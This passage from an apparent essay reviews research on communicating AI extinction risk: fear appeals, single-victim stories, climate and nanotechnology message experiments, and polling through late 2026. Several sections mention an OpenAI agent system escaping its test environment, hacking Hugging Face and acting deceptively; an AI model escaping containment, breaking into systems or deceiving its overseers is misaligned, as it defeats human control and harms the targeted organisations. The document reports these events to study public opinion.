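Only the fall in rated impact in May suggests distraction. It narrowly missed significance, and the larger June experiment found a slight rise instead. In the one clear result, from February, people who read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing present harms, which is the opposite of distraction. So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about biased decisions or lost jobs, and it may make them a little more suspicious of AI in general.

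Whichever headlines they had read, participants also thought AI was much more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and much more likely to do so. Yet they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about the same, which is surprising if a catastrophe means human extinction. Perhaps they weren't picturing extinction, or had already rated job losses and misinformation so high that the scale left no room to rate a catastrophe higher.

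These experiments test what the public thinks, but critics are at least as worried about what governments and companies do. Parliaments have limited time for new laws, whereas a participant can give both kinds of harm a high rating. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' focus on existential risk draws investment into the digital economy at the expense of poorer countries. An experiment using five headlines and a questionnaire can't test that. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

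The same experiments could help test the hope that worry about familiar harms spreads to larger ones, because one group read only about familiar harms. Hoes and Gilardi's paper focuses on distraction, but they published their data, so another researcher could check whether that group became more worried about a catastrophe.

### One victim or many

Tabi Ward led an experiment for her honours thesis that compared stories about a single victim of AI with stories that gave statistics on the size of the problem. The 1,794 participants came from the United States, Britain and Australia. Ward and her colleagues drafted the stories with the June 2023 version of ChatGPT and then edited them. Each story had both versions, and the harms included biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons.

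Participants read one story and reported their concern about AI risks before and after. Concern rose with both versions, but more among people who read about a single victim. They also found their story more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained the difference. This explanation is less certain, because people may call a story vivid when it upsets them for some other reason, such as pity for the victim.

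The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, was the only hypothetical one. The others came from news reports. So a danger can hold people's attention before it has happened, though it may help if readers can picture someone suffering from it. A nerve agent is easier to picture than a machine with the wrong goals, but a writer could still tell the story of an AI takeover through one person, such as an engineer who notices that she can no longer switch a system off.

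These results seem to conflict with the message test, in which storytelling did worse than a plain statement of the risk. Length may explain the difference. A short story has room to introduce someone and make the reader care what happens to her, but the message about the AI therapist was only one sentence long.

One reader of Ward's results pointed out that making people more concerned is a good aim only if they have understood something true. Someone who reads about the nerve agent may become very worried about AI and ask for stricter control of chemicals. That would be a sensible response to the story, but it wouldn't help with AI systems that escape human control.

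### Fear and what people can do about it

A fear appeal is a message meant to frighten people into following its advice. A typical example says that a disease is dangerous, that the reader could catch it, and that a vaccine would prevent it.

*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* summarises the extended parallel process model, which holds that a frightened person can try to control either the danger or the fear. A smoker who reads a leaflet about lung cancer may control the danger by quitting if she thinks she can. If she thinks she can't, she may control the fear instead, perhaps by throwing the leaflet away or deciding that doctors exaggerate. A reader's belief about what she can do is therefore as important as how frightened she is.

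Psychologists call this belief "efficacy", and it has two parts. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can do what the message recommends, and response efficacy is the belief that doing it will help. Response efficacy is usually the bigger problem for warnings about AI, because signing a petition is much easier than believing that the signature will prevent human extinction.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. It compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by d = 0.29. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who got the frightening message would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58% of the time.

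Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, but those without one did not backfire on average. They also worked better when they recommended doing something once, such as getting a vaccination, than when they recommended a lasting habit. They may therefore be better at getting people to sign a petition than at getting them to volunteer for a campaign that lasts years.

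*Threatening communication* found that a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and that efficacy made a difference only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). The analysis covered just six studies, because it included only those that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured what people did.

Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data, but they averaged behaviour together with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated, and fear made no difference in that study. Health organisations also disagree about fear appeals, as researchers do. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the American Centers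 for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

Both sides of this dispute would advise a campaigner who warns about extinction to tell listeners what they can do and why it might help. Leticia García Martínez can tell a parliamentarian that more than 100 colleagues have signed a statement and that Britain could regulate the most powerful systems. Someone who hears only that everyone may die has little to do except worry or stop listening. But most research on fear appeals is about health, where people can often protect themselves. Individuals have no comparable protection against a superintelligent AI, and a campaigner who promised that a treaty would work would be overstating what she knows.

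People also need to believe that a danger applies to them. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish severity (how bad the outcome would be) from susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to the reader). One message in their review told women how common breast cancer was and added, "You also run that risk!" They found that messages stressing susceptibility changed intentions and behaviour. Warnings about AI usually describe severe harm, but they may do more to change behaviour if they also explain why it could happen within the reader's lifetime.

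### Do people turn away from thoughts of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues use terror management theory to argue that most people will dismiss warnings about extinction. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about fear appeals.

If thoughts of death make people protect their self-esteem, a message that mentions death should work better if it recommends something that improves self-esteem, such as exercise, and worse if it asks people to give up something that does, such as tanning. It should also work better after a delay, because people at first push the thought of death away. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for any of these predictions. They also found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average, even though 89 of their 248 samples received a message that mentioned death.

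Tannenbaum and colleagues counted a message as mentioning death only if it used the word, so a leaflet on lung cancer that left the word out went into the other group. Its readers probably thought of death anyway, which would make the groups more alike and an effect harder to find. The theory also predicts that the effects of self-esteem grow stronger after a delay, but there were too few studies to test that.

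An average can also conceal that some people turned away from the message. In a 1966 study by Leventhal and Watts, smokers who got the more frightening message were much less likely to have the check it recommended (d = −1.57), while the choice of message made little difference among non-smokers. Shehryar and Hunt found that a message mentioning death made people committed to drunk driving less favourable to its advice (d = −1.07). In their next study this happened only after a delay, as terror management theory would predict. These samples had 25 to 52 people, so the exact figures mean little, but they fit the finding in Schumpe's pilot study that strongly committed people may respond differently from everyone else. An engineer proud of building AI may have more self-esteem to protect than someone who only uses it.

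A 1965 study by Powell, also in the meta-analysis, varied who was in danger. Men became more favourable to the message's advice when it described a threat to their family (d = 0.84), less favourable when the threat was to themselves (d = −0.52), and hardly changed when it was to the nation (d = 0.01). This is only tentative evidence, because each comparison included at most 28 men, but it is consistent with the success of the messages about children. The same variation would be worth testing in messages about AI, by describing one catastrophe as a threat to the reader, the reader's children or the whole country.

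Fear of death is therefore a weak explanation for why extinction did poorly in the message test. Weapons of mass destruction also kill many people, and that theme ranked in the middle. It seems more likely that people found extinction hard to believe, or couldn't see what they could do about it.

### Films, a real incident and a race with China

Focus groups suggest that disbelief was a large part of the problem. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and August 2026, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a script as they listen to it.

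The July script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophe credible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI system that had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

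The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. The comparison seems to have helped them understand the danger, perhaps because it came with a real event, although Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make the danger easy to dismiss. People could still laugh at a picture of a red-eyed robot shown without a real event.

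Engagious recommends starting with present harms, moving to the Hugging Face incident and then to catastrophe, and ending with specific rules, such as government tests and a way to switch AI systems off in a crisis. This combines the case for familiar harms with the case for plain speaking, and the rules give listeners something to support. It isn't clear which part matters most, because Engagious changed several things between rounds, had no comparison group, and let participants hear one another's reactions.

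The choice of present harm mattered as well. Participants weren't impressed by the claim that AI is making people dumber, because those who used it didn't think it was making them dumber. Participants, especially liberals, responded better to the claim that AI is dehumanising.

Participants in the July round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, a campaigner who wants only those policies may not need to convince anyone about extinction. The finding is less encouraging for someone who wants a worldwide halt to AI development, since all six policies are much weaker than that.

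The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that this could provoke a backlash from people who care strongly about those other dangers or who don't find the comparison credible, though it notes that its data don't clearly show this. The comparison does help by making the claim hard to mistake for one about lost jobs.

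The idea of a race between countries can be used to argue for going faster or for an international agreement. Conservatives in the Engagious groups worried more than liberals did about China getting advanced chips and using them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, a concern close to Senator Ted Cruz's objection to regulation, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A campaigner who mentions the race but not an agreement may leave such listeners thinking that America's only choice is to go faster. An experiment could test this by telling all participants about the race and only half of them about a possible treaty.

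## What experiments on climate, nanotechnology and modified food found

Researchers have tested messages about climate change and older technologies, sometimes on far larger groups than any AI study has used. Balanced information about a new technology divided people in one experiment and barely changed their views in another. In the largest climate study, a frightening message made people more willing to share information but didn't increase support for climate policies. How much of this applies to AI depends on what people already know about it, whether political parties have taken sides, and whether people use it every day.

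### Two paragraphs about nanotechnology

Gabriel Alfour and Wilson both think people would take AI risk more seriously if they knew more about it. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested a similar assumption about nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices on the scale of atoms and molecules. Polls had found that the few Americans who knew about nanotechnology mostly thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Some researchers expected everyone else to agree once they learned more, an idea that *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) calls the familiarity hypothesis.

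In December 2006, about 1,500 Americans read a short definition of nanotechnology. About 350 others read the same definition and two more paragraphs. One paragraph listed benefits such as stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and new medical treatments. The other warned that some of the materials might harm people who breathed them in, and that invisible monitoring devices could threaten privacy. Everyone then rated nanotechnology from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

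The two groups gave almost the same average rating. But Kahan and colleagues had also asked people how society should be organised. They classed people as individualists or communitarians, roughly by whether they put private choice or the common good first, and as hierarchs or egalitarians, by their views on rank and equality.

| Worldview | Read the definition only | Also read the two paragraphs |
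|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The same paragraphs made hierarchical individualists more favourable to nanotechnology and both kinds of communitarian less favourable. The overall average hid this division.

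Kahan and colleagues explain the result with a theory they call cultural cognition. Most people lack the time or training to check technical claims about risk, so they tend to believe the claims that suit their values, and they can do this without noticing. Someone who values free markets has a reason to doubt a warning that would justify restricting them, while someone who blames industry for inequality finds the same warning easy to accept.

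The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame might suggest. The largest shifts were 0.16 points on a four-point scale, and an average of fewer than 90 people per worldview read the two paragraphs. Kahan and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count a difference only in the predicted direction and so make statistical significance easier to reach. Even with these tests, the division between hierarchs and egalitarians was weak. The researchers had also helped develop the theory, so results from an independent team would be more convincing.

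The experiment makes a stronger case against the familiarity hypothesis. Among people who had read only the definition, 81% of those who already knew something about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But those who knew about it also worried less about guns, nuclear power and mad cow disease, and learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to have caused that. More likely, people who are relaxed about risk or enthusiastic about technology hear about new inventions first. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan says the polls had been "confusing cause with effect". The same caution applies to AI, where knowing more has sometimes gone with more concern, as it did among Scott Alexander's readers.

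In 2006 more than 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. AI is much more familiar, since most people have now used a chatbot. But the argument that training can give a system the wrong goals is probably about as new to them as nanotechnology was then, so it might divide people when they first hear it. Chatbot users also have experience with AI, which few people had with nanotechnology, and they may trust that experience more than a paragraph of warnings.

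It is harder to predict how they would divide. An individualist might reject a warning about AI because it leads to regulation, or accept it because a few companies are risking his life without asking him. An egalitarian might distrust those companies but think talk of extinction distracts from lost jobs. Kahan and colleagues think division is avoidable, and suggest that researchers could find ways to present risks that people with different values can all accept. For AI, that would mean testing one warning with several reasons for caring about it, and reporting the results by worldview.

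### Trust and modified food

The fourth view on AI risk is that people listen to speakers they trust. Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003) tested this in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* with 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain. They measured people's attitudes to genetic modification before and after giving them information.

The information had little effect, whichever strategy the researchers used to present it. The characteristics of the source made very little difference either. Frewer and colleagues concluded that people's attitudes mostly shaped their trust, rather than the reverse, so people who already disliked modified food distrusted the sources.

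If people respond to AI warnings in a similar way, a list of famous signatories will mainly impress those who already find the danger plausible. Parliamentarians who suspect company heads of exaggerating might be looking for a reason to dismiss a warning they already disbelieve. In that case, pointing to Geoffrey Hinton's resignation would remove one reason for doubt, but they would find another.

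But people can judge a speaker by their own views on a subject only if they already have some. Someone who has never thought about superintelligence may have to rely on who is talking, so trust could matter more for AI risk than it did for modified food. A shopper also loses little by avoiding modified food, while someone who uses a chatbot for work would notice its absence and so has more reason to resist a warning if she thinks it would mean losing the chatbot.

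In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies*, James Druckman and Toby Bolsen describe experiments on what facts add to arguments about modified food and carbon nanotubes, a product of nanotechnology. Facts influenced opinions no more than background factors such as values did, and adding facts to an argument hardly made it more powerful.

This seems to contradict the British experiments on political conversations, in which AI systems were most persuasive when they gave many facts. One possible reason is that a conversation has room for more facts than a short argument. Another is that people already know roughly what a tax or a border is, but a fact about carbon nanotubes may mean little to someone who has only just learned that they exist. The same could be true of a fact about how AI systems behave in tests.

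Druckman and Bolsen were also interested in motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge new information by whether it supports what one already thinks. Someone who first thinks of AI risk as an idea from films may hear about a system that avoided being shut down and conclude that films influenced the journalist. This would make the first explanation people hear especially important, and many people have already heard one about AI.

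### Dire warnings and a fair world

People may resist a warning because it conflicts with a belief about life in general rather than with their politics. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued this about climate change in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). Many people believe that the world is basically just. A disaster that ruins innocent lives threatens this belief, and they can protect it by doubting that the disaster is coming.

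Their first experiment had 97 students (Blackman, 2011, *From Freakanomics*). The students first rated statements such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice" (Association for Psychological Science, *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*). They then read an article that began with facts about the climate. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the others read one that ended with technology that could reduce emissions.

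Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows* reports that the students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, particularly if they believed strongly in a just world. Those who read the hopeful ending became less sceptical, regardless of how strongly they held that belief.

Strong believers in a just world may differ from other people in many ways, so the second experiment tried to change the belief itself. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people unscrambled sentences, supposedly as a word exercise. Half were given sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others were given sentences saying that justice often won't prevail. Feinberg and Willer report that both experiments supported their explanation.

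Groups of 22 or 23 people are too small to support firm conclusions. The two articles in the first experiment also differed in more than one way, since the hopeful ending was less frightening and offered a solution. Readers of the other article might have reacted differently if it had kept the apocalypse but added the technological solution. Research on fear appeals gives some reason to expect this, because advice about what to do made those messages more effective.

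An AI catastrophe would also kill people regardless of what they deserved, so Feinberg and Willer's argument should apply to it. Their remedy is harder to copy, because nobody has a proven way to control a system far more intelligent than people, whereas a writer on climate change can describe solar panels and wind turbines that already work. A truthful article on AI would have to end less reassuringly, perhaps with a treaty that governments could negotiate, and the experiment doesn't show whether that would be hopeful enough.

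### Fear and a letter to the future

A much larger study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to a frightening message, one of ten other exercises, or a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

Participants then used scales from 0 to 100 to rate their belief in four statements about climate change and their support for nine policies. They also said whether they would share a fact about eating less meat and dairy on social media. They could then have up to eight real trees planted by searching a page of 60 numbers for each tree.

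The frightening message was written in a style that Vlasceanu and colleagues call "doom and gloom". It told people that terrors far worse than melting glaciers and starving polar bears were possible within a young adult's lifetime. Participants reported their emotions before and after reading it.

In the letter exercise, participants imagined that a child then under five had grown up and started a family by 2055, and that the family found a letter the participant had written in 2022. In the letter, participants described what they had done and wanted to do to leave a healthy planet, and how they hoped people would remember them.

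Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide in 60 countries*, analysed 51,224 of the participants by political outlook. The table combines their results with the main ones.

| Outcome, compared with the control group | Frightening message | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No clear rise among liberals or conservatives | Rose among both |
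| Support for climate policies | No clear rise overall, and a fall among conservatives | Rose by 2.6 points, the most of any exercise |
| Willingness to share the fact | Rose by 12.1%, the most of any exercise | Rose by less |
| Trees planted | Fell | Fell |

The frightening message did better on sharing and the letter did better on policy support, so a campaigner who looked at only one measure could choose the wrong message for the other. This matters for AI because people who post warnings online can easily see how often others share them, but not whether they support a law afterwards. The sharing result measures only what people said they would do. The post was a mild tip about food, so the result doesn't show that frightened people want to frighten others.

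The fall in tree planting is probably less serious than it looks, because the task came last and the exercises that reduced planting also took longest, so some participants may have run out of patience. Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, addressed this problem in a further task with 3,055 people from six countries. In each round, participants could rest or click rapidly on boxes to earn a larger donation for charity, and both options took ten seconds.

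Two exercises consistently made people work harder for a climate charity. One described disasters in the participant's own region, and the other presented climate action as patriotic. Cutler and colleagues also found some evidence that the frightening message increased effort, so it is unlikely that fear generally stops people from acting. But their analysis excluded almost half the people who had reached the task, mostly for missing too many rounds, and those who remained may have been unusually diligent.

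### Was it the writing?

The letter comes closest to self-persuasion in these studies because participants had to supply the content. In two other writing exercises, people wrote to themselves from the year 2030 or described how climate change would affect their friends and community. All three exercises raised belief among both liberals and conservatives, while only two of the eight exercises without such writing did.

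This is encouraging for people who want listeners to do some of the thinking, but the exercises differed in much more than whether people wrote. The letter made people think about a child and their own reputation, and people described the community after reading a text on local disasters. One exercise without writing, about successful protests and agreements, also raised belief and policy support on both sides. To isolate the effect of writing, researchers would need to have another group read a letter that someone else had written.

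*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* compared 17 exercises and found that the letter was broadly effective at increasing people's intentions to act and to share information, and their belief that their actions matter.

An AI version of the letter would be harder to write. Almost anyone can tell a child in 2055 that they recycled, took the train or voted for a greener party, but most people have done nothing about AI risk and couldn't say what they might do, so their letters would be short. Having little to write might prompt a few of them to look for something they could do, or it might convince them that the problem is somebody else's responsibility.

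The study also tested ideas close to the other two views. The exercise on local disasters raised belief the most, by 2.3 points. This seems to favour beginning with harms close to home, though a lost job doesn't illustrate AI escaping human control the way a nearby flood illustrates climate change. The Hugging Face incident that Engagious used in its focus groups is a better parallel to the flood.

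Another exercise told people that 99% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. It did not clearly raise belief or policy support among liberals or conservatives, though it led liberals to plant more trees. Many participants had presumably heard about the scientific consensus before. More people might be surprised to learn that prominent scientists fear AI, but campaigners can't claim anything close to 99% agreement.

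### Who reacted badly to the frightening message

Participants' average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100. Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated how the exercises affected people with different levels of initial belief, and found that the frightening message lowered policy support among those who started between 0 and 65. They estimated these starting levels with a statistical model because they hadn't asked participants about their beliefs beforehand.

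Many people are in that range on AI risk, so the result should worry anyone who plans to open a message with extinction. But someone who scored 40 on climate change in 2022 had probably heard the warnings for years and rejected them, while someone who scores 40 on AI risk may never have heard a complete argument. The person new to AI risk could respond more like the uncertain participants, whose belief in climate change rose most after several of the gentler exercises.

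Several of the policies would also have raised the price of fuel, flights or meat, which gives doubtful people a reason to think the warning is exaggerated. Most requests about AI risk would cost the public less.

The kind of negative feeling may matter too. In a 2026 British study, *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, people who felt more fear supported climate policy more, but people who felt more dread did not. The study didn't test whether the feelings caused the support. It would still be worth measuring fear and dread separately after an AI warning, because a message could count as frightening whether it describes a danger or predicts doom.

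Campaigners have reason to be cautious about predicting these effects from experience. Vlasceanu and colleagues describe a linked study in which academics and members of the public forecast the American results. Academics were better than the public at predicting changes in belief and policy support, but neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting or do better than simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would work.

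### Before the parties take sides

Unlike AI, climate change has a long-established political divide. In the control group, liberals believed in climate change more than conservatives did (d = 0.35) and supported climate policies more (d = 0.27), yet both groups planted about five trees on average. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues suggest that conservatives may have had other reasons for planting trees, such as protecting nature. The July focus groups on AI also agreed on policies across the political divide.

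Agreement of this kind may not last. In the nanotechnology experiment, liberals who had read only the definition were slightly more favourable than conservatives (2.78 to 2.66). Among people who also read about the risks and benefits, liberals were slightly less favourable (2.62 to 2.71). These were two random groups questioned in the same fortnight, so the change was not due to parties campaigning on nanotechnology in between. A poll that finds little difference between the parties on AI risk may therefore be a poor guide to what will happen when voters learn more.

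Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, tested how communicators can counter political attacks on science. In experiments with nationally representative American samples, warning people in advance that others would politicise an issue made the politicisation less effective, and scientific consensus then had more influence on their opinions. Correcting the political claims afterwards also helped, but less.

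This favours acting early on AI, for instance by telling lawmakers from both parties that someone will probably try to make it a partisan issue. But the advance warning helped people use information that scientists agreed on, and experts are divided about AI escaping human control. A campaigner who teaches her audience to dismiss a politician's mention of that division as politics has misled them.

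## Do events and speakers move opinion more than arguments?

If events and trusted people change minds about AI more than wording does, polls should shift after a major incident, and a message should work better from some speakers than from others. American concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023. Polls have moved unevenly since then, and few of the changes coincide with a particular event. In an experiment on AI's energy use, the message had a strong effect on people, but who delivered it made almost no difference.

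### Concern since 2023

Our World in Data notes in its *Data update* that most surveys ask a question only once, so long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare. The longest series here is from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results for each year since 2021, when 37% were more concerned.

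The polling company YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm than good, and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks workers whether AI may make their jobs obsolete.

| Share of Americans who | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| are more concerned than excited about AI | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
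| are concerned that AI will end the human race | – | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
| think AI does more harm than good | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| are concerned that AI may make their job obsolete (workers only) | – | 24% | – | 21% | 30% |

Only the second row is about AI risk, and its figure had not risen above its April 2023 level by June 2025. The figures in the other rows can rise because people fear for their jobs or dislike the effect of chatbots on schools. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year.

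YouGov's question is also ambiguous, as a commenter on the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* noted. Someone can be "very concerned" because they think extinction is likely, or because they think it would be terrible even if it's unlikely. The series may therefore mix belief with concern.

### What happened after each event

The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement at the end of May 2023, between YouGov's April and November polls. Concern was 46% in April and 43% in November. If the statement frightened many people, the effect had worn off by November or something else had cancelled it out. Many people may also have been worried already, since by April ChatGPT had been available for five months and an open letter had called for a pause in AI development.

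YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported that the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival rose suddenly that year, after YouGov had been asking the question for six years. The article links the rise to both ChatGPT and the statement. Pew's 14-point jump between 2022 and 2023 has the same two possible explanations, and a yearly poll can't separate their effects.

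Trippenbach and colleagues' search data seem to show a clearer effect. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the statement, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 with the coverage of Adam Raine's suicide. But they did not rise comparably in 2024, when the news covered the death of Sewell Setzer, another American teenager who had grown attached to a chatbot. Focus group participants mentioned both boys when they talked about the worst that AI could do.

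Searches are also a rough guide to opinion. People who have read a full newspaper report have little need to search for the subject, and some of those who do search may be students researching an essay. If the data come from Google's public tool, which scales results to the busiest moment in the period, one large spike would make everything before it look close to zero.

Polls taken before and after the Raine coverage differ on how much opinion changed. In Pew's polls, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by only two points between June 2025 and June 2026, which could be chance. In Gallup's, the share who thought AI does more harm than good rose by eight points. Both shares rose most among people under 30, from 47% to 55% in Pew's polls and from 36% to 47% in Gallup's.

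Young adults might have changed more because they are close in age to the teenagers in these stories. But they are also starting their careers, and McClain and Park found that 73% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024. YouGov found that concern about extinction rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, two months before newspapers reported Raine's death.

### The summer and autumn of 2026

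In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Employees of AI laboratories published a letter the same month, and in September major AI companies called for slower development. Pew finished its latest survey on 28 June, so its surveys can't yet show whether any of this changed opinion.

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society in September, compared with 36% in August. This was the highest figure since Reuters and the polling company Ipsos began asking the question in March. The September poll had a margin of error of three points. If the August poll was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about four points between the two.

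Quinnipiac provides a better test because it asked the same question in March and September, before and after all three events. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of Americans in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. This counts against the idea that a dramatic incident quickly changes general opinion of AI. It is weaker evidence about worry over AI risk, because someone could start to worry about losing control of AI systems without expecting an attack on a software company to affect their daily life.

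Several other polls that autumn found high levels of concern, but without earlier readings we can't tell whether it had risen. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The survey ran from 24 to 28 September (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*), when the break-in and the calls to slow down were both recent news, but many respondents might have given the same answer in June.

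Comparing different polls is no substitute, because the wording makes such a large difference.

| Poll in 2026 | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| May–June | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September | They are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| October | There is a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

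The October figure, from ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), is much closer to the one from before the break-in, probably because "likely" and "high risk" are both harder to agree with than "somewhat concerned". Comparing only the first two rows could therefore make it look as if the break-in had nearly tripled the fear of extinction.

### Why a rise after an event proves little

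Even if a poll repeated the same question and found a large increase, the event might not have caused it, because opinion may already have been changing. If concern had been growing by two points a month since spring, it would probably have grown by two points in the month after the break-in anyway. Pew found, for example, that concern among young adults rose by eight points between 2024 and 2025 and by another eight the following year.

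Events also tend to come close together. The break-in happened in the same month as the employees' letter, so a poll in August would measure the response to both. Jobs, data centres and the midterm elections were in the news too, and any of them could have changed opinions of AI.

It is also hard to separate an event from the arguments people hear about it. In the September Reuters poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. A person who became worried that month may have been reacting to the break-in, to the executives, or to a journalist's explanation of why an AI system would do that. Nate Soares made a similar point when he said somebody had to tell members of Congress about the worrying test results.

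Polls can also understate an event's effect. A poll taken three months after an incident can miss a sharp rise in concern that lasted three weeks. It can also miss a change in how strongly people hold an opinion, if they choose "somewhat concerned" both before and after the incident but have become much more willing to act.

### High concern and low priority

Events might still lead people to rank AI as a more important problem, even if they don't convince more people that it is dangerous. Before the break-in, AI ranked low. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

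That leaves about 2% of voters who expected extinction and also made AI a priority. Roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. These ratios are approximate because the published figures are rounded. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make people only slightly more likely to make it a political priority.

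People may care about AI even if they didn't name it, since they could name only two issues and someone who can't afford a doctor may reasonably put healthcare first. They may also see no way to vote on AI. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press, expects self-driving trucks to take his job and mentioned *The Terminator*, but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

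A few days before the midterm elections, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top three priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. AI may have risen since June, but it didn't become a leading issue even after a summer in which AI agents attacked a company and the industry asked for a slowdown. This should worry campaigners who are waiting for an accident to make AI a priority for voters.

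People don't seem to put AI first among threats to humanity. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction, 9% to 16% chose robots or AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war.

### Is seeing an incident like discovering the risk?

If people trust their own conclusions more than a campaigner's, an incident might persuade them in a way that a speech can't. Someone who reads about the agents' break-in, for example, can conclude for herself that AI systems can escape human control. But almost everyone who knows about the break-in learned of it from OpenAI and journalists, who chose which facts to report and often explained what those facts meant.

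The conclusion people draw may also be narrower than the one campaigners have in mind. In the October poll reported by ABC News, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac's September poll came after a widely reported attack by agents that nobody had told to attack, yet 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and only 33% about autonomous agents doing so. As far as these results show, neither question had been asked before the attack, so it might still have raised both figures.

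The Engagious focus groups suggest that an incident can make a catastrophe seem more plausible when a script connects the two. People who hear only that AI agents hacked a company may decide that companies need better passwords.

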